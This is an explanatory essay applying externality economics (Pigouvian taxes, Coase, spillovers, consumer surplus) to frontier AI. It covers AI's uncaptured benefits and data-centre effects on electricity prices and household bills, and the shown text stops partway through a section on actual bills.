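# Externalities of Frontier AI Development and Their Use in Arguments for Regulation

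## What economists mean by an externality, and how the idea applies to AI companies

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on third parties and is not included in the price paid by those who chose the activity. Factory smoke is the textbook example. The owner pays for coal and labour, and the customer pays for the goods, but the neighbours pay to clean off the soot. Economists have used the idea for about a century to explain how voluntary trade can produce too much of some things and too little of others.

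The same reasoning now appears in debates about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models. Building and running them benefits some people who haven't paid for them. It also harms some people who bought nothing, such as households near data centres and targets of AI-assisted crime, and could harm everyone if the most serious warnings are right. Economists and policy writers cite these effects to argue for taxes, liability, compulsory testing and limits on development. Many of these arguments depend on whether the effect is an externality, but people use the term loosely. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey of AI harms that a tax might address, notes that economists have no single agreed definition.

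### Private cost, external cost and social cost

Economists reason about one more unit of an activity, which they call the marginal unit. Its private cost is what the seller spends to supply it. Its external cost is the harm it does to third parties, in money. Adding the two gives the cost to society:

marginal social cost = marginal private cost + marginal external cost

In a competitive market, the price settles at the private cost, and buyers keep buying until the last unit is worth only that much to them. Neither buyers nor sellers have a reason to count the external cost, so sales continue past the point where another unit is worth its full cost to society. If each unit instead benefits outsiders, buyers stop too early because they consider only their own benefit.

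Suppose, using invented figures, that many companies sell an AI service and that demand follows P = 100 − Q, where P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of units sold. The first unit is worth about 100 dollars to its buyer, and each later unit is worth a dollar less than the one before. Every unit costs 20 dollars to supply and does 30 dollars of harm to outsiders. Competition pushes the price down to the 20-dollar supply cost, so 100 − Q = 20 and companies sell 80 units. The full cost to society is 50 dollars a unit, so the best quantity solves 100 − Q = 50, which gives 50 units. Each of the 30 extra units costs society more than it is worth to its buyer. This gap grows from zero at the fiftieth unit to 30 dollars at the eightieth, so the total waste is the area of a triangle, ½ × 30 × 30 = 450 dollars.

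A Pigouvian tax is a per-unit tax equal to the external cost of one more unit. In this example, the tax is 30 dollars, which raises the price to 50 dollars, and buyers then choose to buy only 50 units.

| | No tax | Tax of 30 | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| Worth to buyers beyond what they pay | 3,200 | 1,250 | 0 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Harm to third parties | 2,400 | 1,500 | 0 |
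| Net gain to society | 800 | 1,250 | 0 |

The best outcome still contains 1,500 dollars of harm, because the units that cause it are worth more than they cost, even with the harm counted. In this example a ban does worse than leaving the market alone, but it would do better if the external cost were above 40 dollars a unit, and it would be the best policy if that cost were above 80 dollars. The tax compensates the outsiders who are harmed only if the government chooses to pass the 1,500 dollars on to them.

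Suppose each unit also gives outsiders a benefit worth 10 dollars, perhaps because other companies learn something from it for free. The net external cost falls to 20 dollars per unit, so the right tax also falls to 20 dollars, and the best quantity rises to 60 units. If the government counted only the harm and charged 30 dollars, sales would stay at 50 units and society would lose 50 dollars of value. If the benefit were 40 dollars, the right policy would be a subsidy of 10 dollars per unit. A government that has estimated only the harm therefore cannot know the right tax, or even whether to tax or subsidise.

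### Pigou's taxes and Coase's reply

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the British economist Arthur Pigou described a person A who, while serving a paying customer B, also helps or harms other people. A cannot charge the people who benefit, and the people who are harmed cannot make A compensate them. His examples included a landowner's game preserve that overruns the neighbour's land with rabbits and a lighthouse used by ships that pay no toll. He considered the most important example to be scientific research, whose rewards pass quickly from the inventor to the general public. Economists now call it a knowledge spillover when people use discoveries that others paid for.

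The lighthouse is also the standard example of a public good. One ship can use the light without leaving less for the next, and the keeper cannot easily exclude anyone. Since people can enjoy a public good without paying, each has a reason to wait for someone else to fund it. A published method for making AI models safer is a public good too, because any developer can read it without using it up.

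Pigou thought that A and B could not fix the problem by rewriting their contract, because the people affected are not party to it, but that the state could, by taxing harmful activities and paying bounties (subsidies) for helpful ones. He pointed to the special taxes on alcohol and to the British petrol duty, which paid for the roads that motor cars wore out. He did not think taxes and subsidies were always enough, and wanted an authority with the power to plan where many people's actions interact in complicated ways, as in building a town.

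Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that this approach obscures the fact that restraining A to protect B harms A. His main example is cattle that stray onto a neighbour's field and destroy crops worth $1 a ton. Two steers destroy three tons a year and three steers destroy six, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the rancher is legally liable for the damage, he keeps the third steer only if it earns him more than his other costs plus $3. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, and he forgoes that money if he keeps it. The third steer costs the rancher $3 in both cases, so the herd ends up the same size and the law affects only who pays whom.

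By Coase's reasoning, a rule that delays a new AI model by six months spares outsiders some harm but also deprives would-be users of the model for those six months, so a regulator has to ask which loss is larger.

The cattle result depends on clear legal rights and on bargaining that costs nothing, an assumption Coase called "very unrealistic". People have to find each other, explain what they want, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Coase thought regulation might well work better than private deals for smoke that drifts over a whole town. He also believed that economists overrate regulation, that officials make mistakes under political pressure, and that doing nothing is often the cheapest course. He called for comparing, case by case, what markets, firms and governments achieve in practice, though people sometimes cite him as an opponent of all intervention.

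### Why dispersed victims cannot bargain with an AI developer

Most third parties to frontier AI cannot take the first step on Coase's list, which is to find out whom to deal with. A woman whose voice a fraudster will clone next year does not know it yet, and neither does the company whose model the fraudster will use, so the two cannot negotiate. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal identity and liability for AI agents, gives the examples of a pedestrian struck by an AI-operated vehicle, a neighbour whose property a drone damages and the victim of a deepfake. Customers can discipline a careless company by going elsewhere, but these people never chose a company.

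The problem is worse when many people are affected. Suppose ten million people each stand to lose 5 dollars from a flaw that the developer could fix for 20 million dollars. The fix is worth 50 million dollars to them together, but hardly anyone would spend an afternoon trying to save 5 dollars. The fix is also a public good, because it would protect people whether or not they contributed, so each person does best to let the others pay.

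*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models an economy in which each firm that automates reduces customer spending at all its rivals, yet every firm profits from automating whatever the others do. Non-binding negotiation would not solve this problem because it leaves that incentive unchanged. A binding contract could stop the signatories from cheating, but it would not make any firm sign, since a firm that stays out benefits from the others' restraint without limiting its own automation.

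Bargaining also requires knowing who holds the legal right and who caused the harm. Authors and AI companies are still in court over whether training a model on copyrighted books requires permission, and until the law is clear neither side knows who should pay. Identifying who caused a harm is particularly difficult with AI agents, which are programs that take actions on a person's behalf. Internalising an external cost means making the party that causes it take it into account, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that no liability rule can do this unless someone can trace the harm to an actor. That requires a record of what the agent decided and did.

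Some writers expect AI itself to make bargaining over externalities easier. *The Coasean Singularity* argues that agents that search, negotiate and trade for people could dramatically cut transaction costs. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, a policy researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, presents such bargaining as a hopeful vision for society. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) applies the idea to individual artists and writers, whose agents would license their work to AI developers, and adds a system of supervision because markets between agents could fail in new ways. The idea is most plausible where both sides already know each other and it is clear who holds the right, as with a novelist and a developer, or a data centre and the residents of the street behind it. It helps much less when nobody can identify the victims in advance, or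 when everyone in a group hopes that someone else will pay.

### Effects that look like externalities

Writers on AI often use the word for four other things, and each calls for a different policy or none.

The most common confusion is with pecuniary externalities, which affect other people only through market prices. *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986) contrasts them with technological externalities, which directly affect another person's welfare or another firm's profit, as dirty air does. When a price falls by a dollar, sellers lose a dollar on each sale and buyers gain it, so in a competitive market the gains and losses cancel. Pigou used the same logic against canal owners who wanted compensation from the railways. A translation agency that loses business to a cheap AI service suffers a real loss, but its former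 customers gain as much.

The gains and losses from a price change cancel out only under conditions that real economies do not meet. Greenwald and Stiglitz prove that where information is imperfect or some markets are missing ("for practical purposes, all economies"), price changes do alter total welfare, and some set of taxes and subsidies could almost always make everyone better off. They leave aside whether any legislature would enact it. The missing market that matters most for AI is insurance against a fall in one's earning power. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, illustrate this kind of gap with a small example in which two groups choose how to produce their goods before they know which of two conditions will hold, and trade afterwards. Without intervention, both groups take too little risk. If everyone took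 more, each group's expected utility would rise from 1.2091 to 1.2106. With different numbers, though, people take too much risk and everyone would gain from caution. A missing insurance market is therefore a good reason to doubt that falling wages are a harmless transfer, but it gives little guidance on whether policy should slow automation or speed it up.

An internality is a harm that people do to themselves through a mistake or bias. In *Regulating Internalities*, Allcott and Sunstein (2015) use a model in which a product has a true value v to a person, but he buys it whenever v − b exceeds the price, where b is his bias against it. For a product that people overuse, b is negative, and a tax equal to the size of the bias corrects the choice. The algebra is the same as for a Pigouvian tax, but the justification is different. Rules against externalities protect other people and so are not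 paternalistic, as *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) explains, whereas a rule against an internality needs evidence that users misjudge their own interests. Brian Mannix and Susan Dudley argue, in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Point/Counterpoint* (2015), that regulators who control consumers for their own good have given up any objective idea of the public good. Allcott and Sunstein partly agree, conceding that their framework does not support overruling someone who has gathered the relevant information, made an active choice and interpreted the evidence differently from the regulator.

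Consumer surplus is the difference between what a good is worth to its users and what they pay for it. The 3,200 dollars in the first column of the table is consumer surplus. Someone who would pay up to 60 dollars a month for a chatbot but pays 20 gains 40 dollars a month. Economists try to measure such gains by asking how much people would have to be paid to give up a service. The gain should be counted in any estimate of what AI is worth, but it doesn't justify a subsidy, because users already consider it when deciding whether to subscribe.

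Unfairness is also distinct from an externality. AI may make a few shareholders very rich, and a government may want to tax them for that reason alone, but an unequal result can come from trades that harm no outsider. Faivre and Cen treat the uneven burden of data centres, which often falls on poorer rural residents, as one of the signs of an externality. This seems mistaken, because a burden spread evenly over every household in the country would be just as external. In their list of reasons to tax AI, they separate redistribution from correcting harm, which is sounder.

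### Who counts as a third party

A third party to an AI service is anyone other than its seller and buyer. A finished AI product comes out of a chain of sales, so who counts as a third party changes from one sale to the next. A developer is the company that trains a model, and a deployer builds the model into a product or uses it.

| What changes hands | Seller | Buyer | Examples of third parties |
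|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip maker | Data-centre operator | People living near the chip plant |
| Computing time | Data-centre operator | Developer | People living near the data centre |
| Access to a model | Developer | Deployer | The deployer's customers |
| A finished product | Deployer | User | Bystanders whom the user helps, deceives or injures |

When a bank runs its helpline on a developer's model, a customer who loses money through bad advice is outside the contract between the bank and the developer, but has a contract with the bank. If the bank must compensate the customer, it will pay less for an unreliable model or insist on guarantees, which passes the cost back to the developer, the company that can fix the model. A bystander has no contract with either company, so the cost of harm to them is not passed back in this way. Mergers can have a similar effect to contracts. When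 one company runs the data centre, trains the model and sells the product, harm that one of these businesses does to another becomes the company's own cost, just as a landowner who owns both the cattle and the crops would count the trampled wheat as a loss.

These distinctions are harder to apply to AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an agent that orders supplies for a business. The externalities the paper lists are the effects on the vendor, a rival's revenue, the manufacturer's cash and the safety of workers who rely on the goods, since none of these people authorised the agent. This list is too broad, because the vendor is a party to the sale and the rival's loss is mostly pecuniary. The risk to workers is the clear external cost if nobody pays them for bearing it. An agent differs from a careless clerk in the scale of its errors, because it may place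 forty orders before anyone checks.

### A test, and three cases

Four questions sort most AI effects.

1. Who gains or loses, and are they the buyer or the seller?
2. Did they agree to the effect, knowing roughly what it was?
3. Does a price, a payment or an enforceable duty to compensate already cover it?
4. Does it reach them only through market prices?

An effect is a technological externality if it falls on an outsider who did not agree to it, no payment covers it, and it is more than a change in prices.

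When a user comes to depend on a chatbot and their health suffers, the externality is the cost to other people, such as relatives who give up work to provide care or a public health service that pays for treatment. The user chose the service, so the harm to the user is an internality if they misjudged the risk. If the company knew of a danger and did not disclose it, the user's consent was not informed, and economists treat the hidden defect as a separate market failure. A child's consent counts for even less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of weekly users, but attachment is not the same as injury, and research on mental health is still small and short-term.

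A data centre can harm neighbours who bought nothing from it and agreed to nothing. Fumes from its generators can reach their homes, and their water pressure can drop, as Faivre and Cen report from some host communities. Both are technological externalities unless the operator pays for them. How to classify a higher electricity bill depends on why it rose. If new demand has simply bid up the price of power, the household's loss is the power company's gain and the effect is pecuniary. If the utility built lines for a data centre that then used less power than forecast, and spread the cost over all its customers, the household is paying for capacity it never asked for, and the argument that its loss is cancelled by the power company's gain no longer applies.

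Suppose that criminals use an AI model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and shut down its wards. The hospital and its patients took no part in the sale of the model to the attackers, and the loss does not come through prices. Even if the hospital subscribes to the same model for its paperwork, it has not agreed to be attacked. The loss is clearly an external cost, but how much of it to charge to the developer is harder to settle. The attackers chose to commit a crime, the software's maker left the flaw, and the hospital may have put off a repair that would have cost very little, a fact Coase would have considered relevant. The attackers might also have managed with some other tool. The developer's share is the damage from attacks that would not have happened without its model, offset by the damage prevented when defenders use the same model to find flaws first.

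## Benefits that AI companies do not capture

When someone uses an AI model to find and repair a software flaw, a hospital that avoids a cyberattack as a result benefits without paying the model's developer. Inventors have always created value they could not charge for, and economists have spent decades estimating what share of an invention's value its inventor captures.

Innovators keep only part of the value they create, partly because customers usually pay less than a product is worth to them. Rivals can often copy an invention for less than it cost to create, and competition then pushes the price down. Later inventors also build on it in ways nobody foresaw. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) gives the example of Einstein's general relativity, which engineers needed to build the satellite navigation that ride-hailing companies such as Uber depend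 on.

The economist William Nordhaus (2004) estimated how much of the social return from innovation in the United States went to the innovators. When a new technique lowers the cost of making something, the innovator gains extra profit and customers gain a lower price, so he could infer the split from how profits and prices changed as productivity rose. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, summarise his result: innovators kept only around 3% of the social return from the major technological advances of the late twentieth century. Much of the other 97% went to customers, who are parties to the sale, so that part is not an external benefit.

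### Private and social returns to research

The private return on research is what it earns for the company that pays for it, while the social return also counts what everyone else gains or loses. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separates two effects that one company's research has on others. Knowledge spillovers make companies with similar technology more productive. Business stealing reduces the profits of companies with similar products, because a better product takes their customers.

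To tell the two apart, they measured how close each pair of US companies was in technology, using patents, and in products, using sales by industry. If one company holds all its patents in one class and another splits its patents evenly between that class and a second, their technological closeness is about 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. A company's exposure to spillovers is then a weighted sum over all other companies:

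knowledge available to company i = Σ (closeness of i and j × research stock of j)

The same sum, weighted by product closeness, measures a firm's exposure to business stealing. A simple comparison could still mislead, because rising demand might lead a whole field both to spend more on research and to become more productive. The economists therefore used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter research spending for reasons unrelated to demand. They found that the social return was at least twice the private return. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) applied the method to 1,985 companies with data up to 2015 and estimated a social return of 58% and a private return of 14%.

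Business stealing, by contrast, can make research worth more to a company than to society. The profit a company takes from its rivals is a transfer, but the money it spends to win that profit is a real cost. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a slightly better chatbot, takes $1.2 billion of profit from its rivals and gives users an improvement worth $100 million. The developer gains $200 million, but society loses $900 million. If most research were like this, companies would do too much of it. Lucking and colleagues found that spillovers outweighed business stealing across US companies, so the social return on research was higher than the private return.

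Frontier AI may be more prone to business stealing than most industries. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) studied card payments by 174 million US consumers. They found that the major AI providers keep only 20% to 45% of their paying customers for a year, that switching rises around major model releases, and that consumers increasingly treat the services as close substitutes. Companies might spend heavily to take each other's subscribers under these conditions, but the findings don't show how much of that spending is wasteful, since people may be switching to better models. Spillovers may also be unusually large. Bloom and colleagues found lower social returns at smaller companies because they work in technological niches, whereas frontier developers work in a crowded field where many others can use what they learn.

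Jones and Summers avoided having to separate these effects by looking at the whole economy. They imagined that the United States stops innovating for one year and then resumes with exactly the same projects. It saves a year's research spending but reaches every later level of income a year late. If innovation normally raises income by a fraction g each year, people are poorer by that fraction in every year that follows. The benefit per dollar of research is

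(g ÷ r) ÷ (x ÷ y)

where r is the rate at which people discount future income and x ÷ y is the share of national income spent on research. With growth of 1.8%, a discount rate of 5% and research spending of 2.7% of income, each dollar yields $13.30. Business stealing cancels out, because national income includes both the winner's gain and the loser's loss, and total spending includes the projects that failed.

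That baseline assumes that research causes all growth and that the benefits arrive at once. With an average delay of 20 years, the figure falls to $4.90. If the calculation instead includes the cost of all the new equipment that workers need to use the inventions, the figure falls to $4. Jones and Summers settle on about $5 as a conservative estimate, and calculate that health gains and benefits to other countries could raise it above $20.

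These are averages, but the case for a subsidy depends on what one more dollar of research would achieve. Their estimates of the return on that extra dollar run from $3.70 to $11.40, depending on whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. All the figures cover US research in general, so the return on AI research could be higher or lower. They also include gains to paying customers and leave out most harm to third parties, because national income does not subtract that harm. A high return on innovation is therefore no evidence that its external costs are small.

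### What users gain from chatbots

The best-known estimate of AI's benefits so far measures the benefits to users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American users of AI tools whether they would give up all of them for a month in exchange for a single amount, drawn at random for each person from seven between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused each amount gives a demand curve. The median valuation is the amount that half of users would accept, and the mean is the area under the curve up to $500. The surveys had 1,491 usable responses in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026.

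| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean valuation per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median valuation per month | $3.39 | $11.40 |
| US users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The annual surplus is the mean monthly valuation multiplied by the number of users and by twelve. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* used a later survey to put it at $183 billion in July 2026, 58% more than a year earlier. The growth since March came from new users, because the average valuation fell slightly.

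The median user would give up every chatbot for a month for about $11. The mean is $124.50, about eleven times the median, because a minority of users value the tools very highly. In March 2026, 12% of respondents turned down even $500. Counted at $500 each, they contribute about $60 of the mean.

Several features of the surveys could bias the total in different directions. Respondents did not have to go through with the exchange. Collis's *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* reports that people valued Facebook 3.5 times higher when the offer was real, which suggests that the AI figures could be too low. The $500 cap also lowers the mean.

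However, people who answer online surveys may be unusually keen on AI. A quarter of the March respondents had a paid subscription, which would imply that about 14% of all working-age adults had one. But Egan and colleagues found in card records that only 2.9% of consumers paid one of the four major providers in April 2026. Employer-paid subscriptions explain some of this gap, though probably not all.

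The speed of growth is uncertain too. Collis attributes the $98 figure to a survey at the end of 2024, while the later paper dates it to July 2025, so the rise to $124.50 may have taken fifteen months instead of eight.

*The Progression of "Free" Digital Content to AI*, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, treats free services as a barter in which people receive content in return for exposure to advertising or marketing. Counting such content adds 0.22 percentage points a year to US economic growth between 2022 and 2025, up from 0.09 points between 1995 and 2022. The estimate covers all free media and information, so AI accounts for only part of it.

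### Why most of this is not an externality

Users keep far more of the value than the companies do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the US surplus with consumer revenue of about $14.2 billion worldwide in 2025. But the users are the buyers, and they already count this gain when they decide whether to subscribe, so a subsidy would mainly attract people who value the service at less than it costs to provide. People with free accounts also count their own benefit, which they weigh against a price of zero, so if anything they ignore the company's running costs.

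Uncaptured consumer surplus can lead to too little investment in developing models, although no third party is involved. A company will not spend $10 billion on a model that would bring it $8 billion, even if users would value it at $30 billion. This problem doesn't seem to be holding AI developers back at present. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reports that investment in data centres has risen sharply in response to current and expected demand.

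Any cost-benefit test of a rule should also count consumer surplus. By the March 2026 estimate, a law that took every AI tool away from US users for a month would cost them about $14 billion. That estimate is based on a survey question about losing all the tools at once. A rule that removed one product would cost users much less, because most could switch to another. If a rule restricted only the newest model, the cost to users would be the difference in value between that model and the best one still available.

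### Benefits that do reach outsiders

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they left out externalities, including any change in the rate of scientific discovery. AI companies now publish proofs and scientific findings that their models helped produce. A published proof is a public good, and the company earns little from it beyond reputation.

The size of the benefit depends on when someone else would have found the same result. By the logic of Jones and Summers's lost year, if mathematicians would have reached a proof five years later without AI, the company has given the world five extra years' use of it and freed the mathematicians to work on something else. Nobody can observe when they would have reached it. The returns Jones and Summers calculated are the closest guide, but they average over all kinds of research.

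There is more direct evidence that rivals also copy techniques. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used regressions on 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 to separate the effect of computing power from progress shared across the industry and from advantages specific to one developer. At the frontier, computing power explains 80% to 90% of the differences in performance, so secret techniques account for little of the leaders' advantage. Shared progress was large enough that reaching a given score on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, took 7.5 times less computing power in late 2024 than in early 2023.

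Copying is only one source of that shared progress. University researchers publish methods that every company can use, and developers may discover the same method independently. Some knowledge also stays private, since some developers train smaller models up to 61 times more efficiently than others. The factor of 7.5 is best read as an upper limit on what developers gained from one another over that period. It measures saved computing power, which nobody can convert directly into dollars of external benefit.

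Some developers spread knowledge more deliberately by releasing open-weight models. They publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, describe the hoped-for benefits of open practices: more researchers try more directions, start-ups can enter the market more cheaply, and the public can watch what developers do. They add that a company will share its work only if it expects to profit in some other way, and that such profits are hard to predict while the technology is changing quickly.

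A start-up that builds on free weights receives a real external benefit, equal to what the weights save it over its next-best option, such as renting access to a closed model. If open weights also force closed developers to cut their prices, the customers' further gain is pecuniary, because the developers lose the same amount. The Stanford surveys cannot separate either effect because they estimate a single value for all AI tools. A full estimate would also have to subtract the harm done by people who download the weights to commit crimes.

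Published safety research is also a public good, and it has the weakest link between what a developer spends and what it gets back. Suppose a method for detecting deceptive behaviour in models costs $30 million to develop, would save each of five developers $10 million, and would prevent $100 million of harm to outsiders. The method is worth $150 million in total, but no developer would fund it alone. The value of safety research is also hard to measure because its main benefit is the absence of accidents.

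Companies have commercial reasons to pay for some safety work. Bryan and Teodoridis point out that competition to build better coding assistants may make models easier to control, because programmers want tools that do what they ask. The argument that safety research is a public good is strongest for research that protects people other than the customer, and for tests and methods that work equally well on a rival's models.

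Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effect on US productivity growth appeared small as of mid-2026, which suggests that these spillovers were not yet transforming the economy. But published discoveries can take decades to reach products, so the small effect so far is weak evidence of how large the spillovers will eventually be.

### Supporting research without excusing harm

Economists usually infer from spillovers that governments should support research. Bryan and Teodoridis argue that governments should also steer it, because companies choose projects by what they expect to earn, which is a poor guide to what others will gain. A government therefore has to encourage research in general while discouraging work on harmful technology, mediocre products with few spillovers, and whichever approach is fashionable. They suggest that institutions outside the private sector may be better placed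 to encourage safety work, basic advances that are hard to profit from, and features that help workers instead of replacing them.

Officials who steer the development of a technology can make serious mistakes when they know little about the alternatives. In the 1950s, engineers were studying dozens of kinds of nuclear reactor. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and the world's nuclear industry came to rely on light-water reactors. According to Bryan and Teodoridis, even then experts did not consider these the most promising design for efficiency or safety. Because of the same risk, a government that funds AI safety research has reason to spread its money over several approaches.

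It is less clear whether spillovers also justify gentler rules for harmful products. Bryan and Teodoridis warn that a company will innovate too little if it pays for all the harm from an invention but collects only part of the benefit. The concern is valid when the same activity produces both effects, as in the earlier example where a $10 benefit to outsiders reduced the right tax from $30 to $20. But the benefit and the harm can often be separated. If a company publishes research worth $50 million to outsiders and sells a product that does them $30 million of harm, excusing the harm encourages it to sell more of the product but gives it no reason to publish more research. Paying the company for the research and charging it for the harm would improve both decisions.

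When developers learn by releasing products and seeing how people use them, a rule that keeps a product off the market also prevents some research. Bryan and Teodoridis would therefore restrict AI in advance only where a harm is specific, foreseeable and preventable. They prefer liability for harms that are harder to predict. They do not want to exempt companies from it, because a developer that gains from being first and pays nothing for accidents has a strong incentive to rush.

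## Electricity, water and air around data centres

Frontier AI runs in data centres, and some of its harms fall on people who live near them or share their power grid. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) reports that data centres used about 4.5% of US electricity in 2024, more than double their consumption five years earlier, and could use 9% to 17% by 2030. AI accounts for only part of this, because data centres also run streaming services, websites and office software. Most studies don't separate these uses, so their figures overstate AI's own effect.

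Higher power prices are mostly a pecuniary externality, while smoke, carbon dioxide and noise are technological ones. The cost of expanding the grid is harder to classify.

### Wholesale prices and the PJM auctions

A grid operator meets demand by running the cheapest power plants first. The last plant it needs sets the price that all of them receive, so a large new customer can raise the price for everyone. Suppose a region buys 100 megawatt-hours at $40 each, and a new data centre needs 10 more, which raises the price to $45. The existing customers then pay $500 more for the same power. That $500 is a transfer to the plants that supply them, because the data centre's own payments, at $45 per megawatt-hour, cover the extra fuel.

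*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) estimates how much data centres raise wholesale electricity prices, using a model of every large fossil-fuel generator in the lower 48 states. For each hour from 2021 to 2025, the model calculates the cheapest way to meet demand with and without data centres. Existing data centres raised prices by 2% to 6% on average, and by much more near the largest clusters. If companies build all their proposed data centres by 2028 and use them heavily, prices could rise by 50%, while a moderate build-out would raise them by about 20%. The historical estimates hold the supply of power plants fixed, so they leave out any plants that investors built because they expected the new demand.

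The fiercest dispute is over PJM, the company that runs the grid for 67 million people in Washington, D.C., and 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. In PJM's capacity auctions, power plant owners sell a promise to be available when demand peaks. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) reports that the price of a megawatt of capacity for one day rose from $28.92 in the auction for 2024/25 to $269.92 in the auction for 2025/26. It has exceeded $320 in all three auctions since then, even with a temporary cap.

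Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's markets, has estimated what the auctions would have cost without data centres. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centres (38%), and $29.4 billion of the cost of the last four auctions (46%). Other customers bear only part of this. Data centres pay some of it themselves, and Power Magazine notes that utilities do not pay the auction price for power they generate or have already bought under contract.

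Utility Dive (2026) reported that these capacity costs made up $10.48, or 9%, of the $116.53 wholesale price of a megawatt-hour in PJM through July 2026. That figure excludes any effect of data centres on the price of the energy itself. Energy prices accounted for about $23 of the $38 rise in the total price between the first halves of 2025 and 2026.

Some critics blame the auctions more than the data centres. Greene and Willey (2026), in *The capacity market crisis is a design problem*, argue that PJM came to depend too heavily on short-term prices. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that its errors cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. These explanations are compatible with the monitor's, because data centres accounted for most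 of the extra demand and a badly designed auction can make each extra megawatt far more expensive than it needs to be.

High prices should eventually attract new power plants and bring prices back down, but the response so far has been small. The latest auction drew about 525 megawatts of new or upgraded capacity, against forecast data-centre demand of 21,470 megawatts. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* that PJM has also missed its target for spare capacity. If that shortage caused a blackout, the harm would no longer be pecuniary, because households would lose power however much they were willing to pay.

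### How regulated rates blur the line

Most households buy power at rates that a state commission approves. The rates have to cover fuel and the fixed cost of lines, substations and, in many states, power plants. NRDC, an environmental group, gives the basic rule in *AI Should Pull Its Own (Electric) Weight*: a data centre lowers other customers' bills if it pays more than the utility spends to serve it, and raises them if it pays less.

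Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 20 billion kilowatt-hours, so it must charge 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. It then spends another $300 million a year on equipment to serve a new one-gigawatt data centre. If the utility spreads its fixed costs evenly over all the power it sells, the new charge depends on how much power the data centre buys.

| | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour |
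|---|---|
| No data centre | 5.0 cents |
| Data centre runs at full power all year | 4.5 cents |
| Data centre uses a fifth of that | 6.0 cents |
| Data centre uses a fifth but pays for 85% | 4.7 cents |

If the data centre runs at full power, it covers part of the cost of the existing grid, and other customers gain. If most of the expected demand never materialises, households pay for grid equipment that nobody needed. This is a real external cost, even though they pay it through higher prices. The utility has little reason to prevent this if the commission lets it recover the money from its other customers.

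Billions of dollars can depend on a single forecast of electricity demand. Harvard Magazine's *How AI Could Be Raising Your Energy Bill* (2025) describes a $10 billion data centre that Meta planned for a Louisiana parish of 20,000 people, which would need about 2.2 gigawatts. In PJM, customers already pay for capacity that future data centres may or may not use. According to Utility Dive, PJM's market monitor attributed $6.5 billion of one auction's costs to data centres, including about $6.2 billion for sites not yet built. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it took data centres out of the forecast.

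In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled how data centres in Texas affect household bills through wholesale prices and through regulated charges for new transmission lines. They assumed that companies complete all 371 announced projects by 2030, adding 38.9 gigawatts of nearly constant demand, and that the grid expands at the lowest cost. In this scenario, residential power costs 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour in the summer season, or about $16 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Wholesale prices cause 68% of the increase and transmission charges cause 32%. The increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which year's weather the model uses.

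Companies rarely build everything they announce, but the wholesale part of the increase would not shrink in proportion to the number of projects. If companies built only a quarter of them, it would fall from 1.12 cents to 0.67 cents. If developers can build new gas plants next to the data centres, the total rise in residential costs falls to 0.92 cents. That would save households money but bring the exhaust closer to the people who live beside the sites.

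### What has happened to household bills

Studies of actual bills differ on whether data centres have raised them. Watten and colleagues, two of whom work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by power companies, found that data centres lowered average US rates between 2015 and 2024. Simply comparing states could mislead, because companies may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap. So the researchers looked for something that affects where data centres are built but has no other link to power prices, and chose the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan assigned to each state.

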